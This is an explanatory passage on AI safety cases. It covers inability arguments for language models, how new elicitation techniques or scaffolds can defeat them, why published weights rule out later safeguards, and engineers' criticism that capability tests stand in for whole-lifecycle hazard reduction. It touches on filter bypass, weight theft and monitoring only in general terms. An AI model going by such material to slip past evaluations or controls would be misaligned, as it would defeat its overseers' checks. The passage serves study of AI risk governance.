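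There are few public examples of a developer raising a released model's risk rating because somebody found a new capability. The nearest case is from November 2026 and concerns that same threshold. Models cross it if they could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Some of METR's staff have had employee-like access to Anthropic since October. METR reported that the August Risk Report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The same month, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.

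It isn't clear that METR's findings caused the change. Anthropic attributed the change to the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed in current ones.

### Once the weights are public

A company that keeps its weights private can respond to a newly discovered capability by adding a filter, restricting access or withdrawing the model. If a company has published the weights, none of these measures affects the copies people have already downloaded. The Code requires a company to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or deletes them.

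The developer can still warn people, offer tools for defence and decide not to publish the next model. But a margin that lasts only until the next assessment is no longer enough. In the earlier example, a model that completes 30% of the tasks would reach the 60% threshold after ten months if techniques kept adding three points a month. A company with private weights could add safeguards in the ninth month.

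Publishing a model also helps researchers find hidden capabilities, because anyone can then examine and fine-tune it. The Code accepts publication as one way to give evaluators access. Google DeepMind would even allow publication of a model past a critical threshold if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The company couldn't reverse that decision if researchers then found a worse capability than expected.

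### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and AI developers have adopted it in recent years. The simplest kind for a language model argues from inability:

1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could contribute to severe harm.
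2. Each of them requires the model to have a certain capability.
3. A model with that capability would pass a certain set of tests.
4. The testers got the model to perform about as well as anyone else will during the period in question.
5. The model failed the tests by a sufficient margin.

If all of this is true, the model can't contribute seriously to the harm during that period. Google DeepMind reasons similarly. It defines its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, and it accepts the risk from any model below all its thresholds because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required".

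A new technique defeats the fourth premise. The developer may have thought of every route to harm and chosen excellent tests that the model really failed, but the conclusion is still wrong if somebody later finds a way to make the model pass them. A scaffold can also defeat the second premise, because it may supply part of the capability that the model would otherwise need.

Years of use without an incident can't repair the argument, because the fourth premise is about the best results anyone can get from the model, not the results users usually get. The developer can make the premise more plausible by limiting the argument to a shorter period, since a much better technique is less likely to be found within six months than within ten years. It can then renew the argument with new tests. If the weights are public, the developer can't choose the period, because people can keep using the model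 indefinitely.

Unlike other safety cases, a sound inability argument shows that the model is harmless even if someone bypasses its filters or steals its weights. An argument from safeguards has to show that attackers won't manage to do either.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they start developing the system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. For language models, researchers have mostly written arguments about a single decision, whether to release a finished model. They present the model as safe because the developer couldn't find a problem with it.

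The paper compares this with jet engines. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, and they consider aircraft safe both because none crashed during testing and because many design decisions made a crash less likely.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, leaving out the argument that should connect the two. That argument would have to explain why nobody else could succeed where the testers failed, and a new technique can undermine that explanation.

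Their alternative is to look for ways to reduce each hazard at every stage. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer would first consider what the training data contains, then train the model to refuse, add further safeguards, and finally monitor its use. The developer would record the remaining risk, and a named person or body would decide whether to accept it. An earlier paper from the University of York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), likewise calls for a safety case that covers the whole system and the setting where people use it, not just the model's capabilities.

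This approach would offer some protection against later discoveries. A new prompt can draw less from a model that never saw the dangerous material, and monitoring may catch what earlier stages missed. But a model can acquire the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or look it up with a search tool, so filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will remain incapable.

Defenders of capability-based cases don't claim that such cases will always be enough. Anthropic proposes that when a risk first becomes plausible, the argument "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". It says developers should add evidence about monitoring, access restrictions and the model's tendencies as models improve. Some of the researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have also discussed extending safety cases to training, although the critics find those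 discussions too brief.

Developers also have a practical reason to rely on tests. An engineer can explain which parts of an engine keep it running after a bird strike, but nobody can yet tell from a language model's design whether the model could plan a cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues accept that tests could be an important part of the evidence, and they doubt that mathematical proof will work for such large networks. They object to treating a model's failure on a test as almost the entire safety case.
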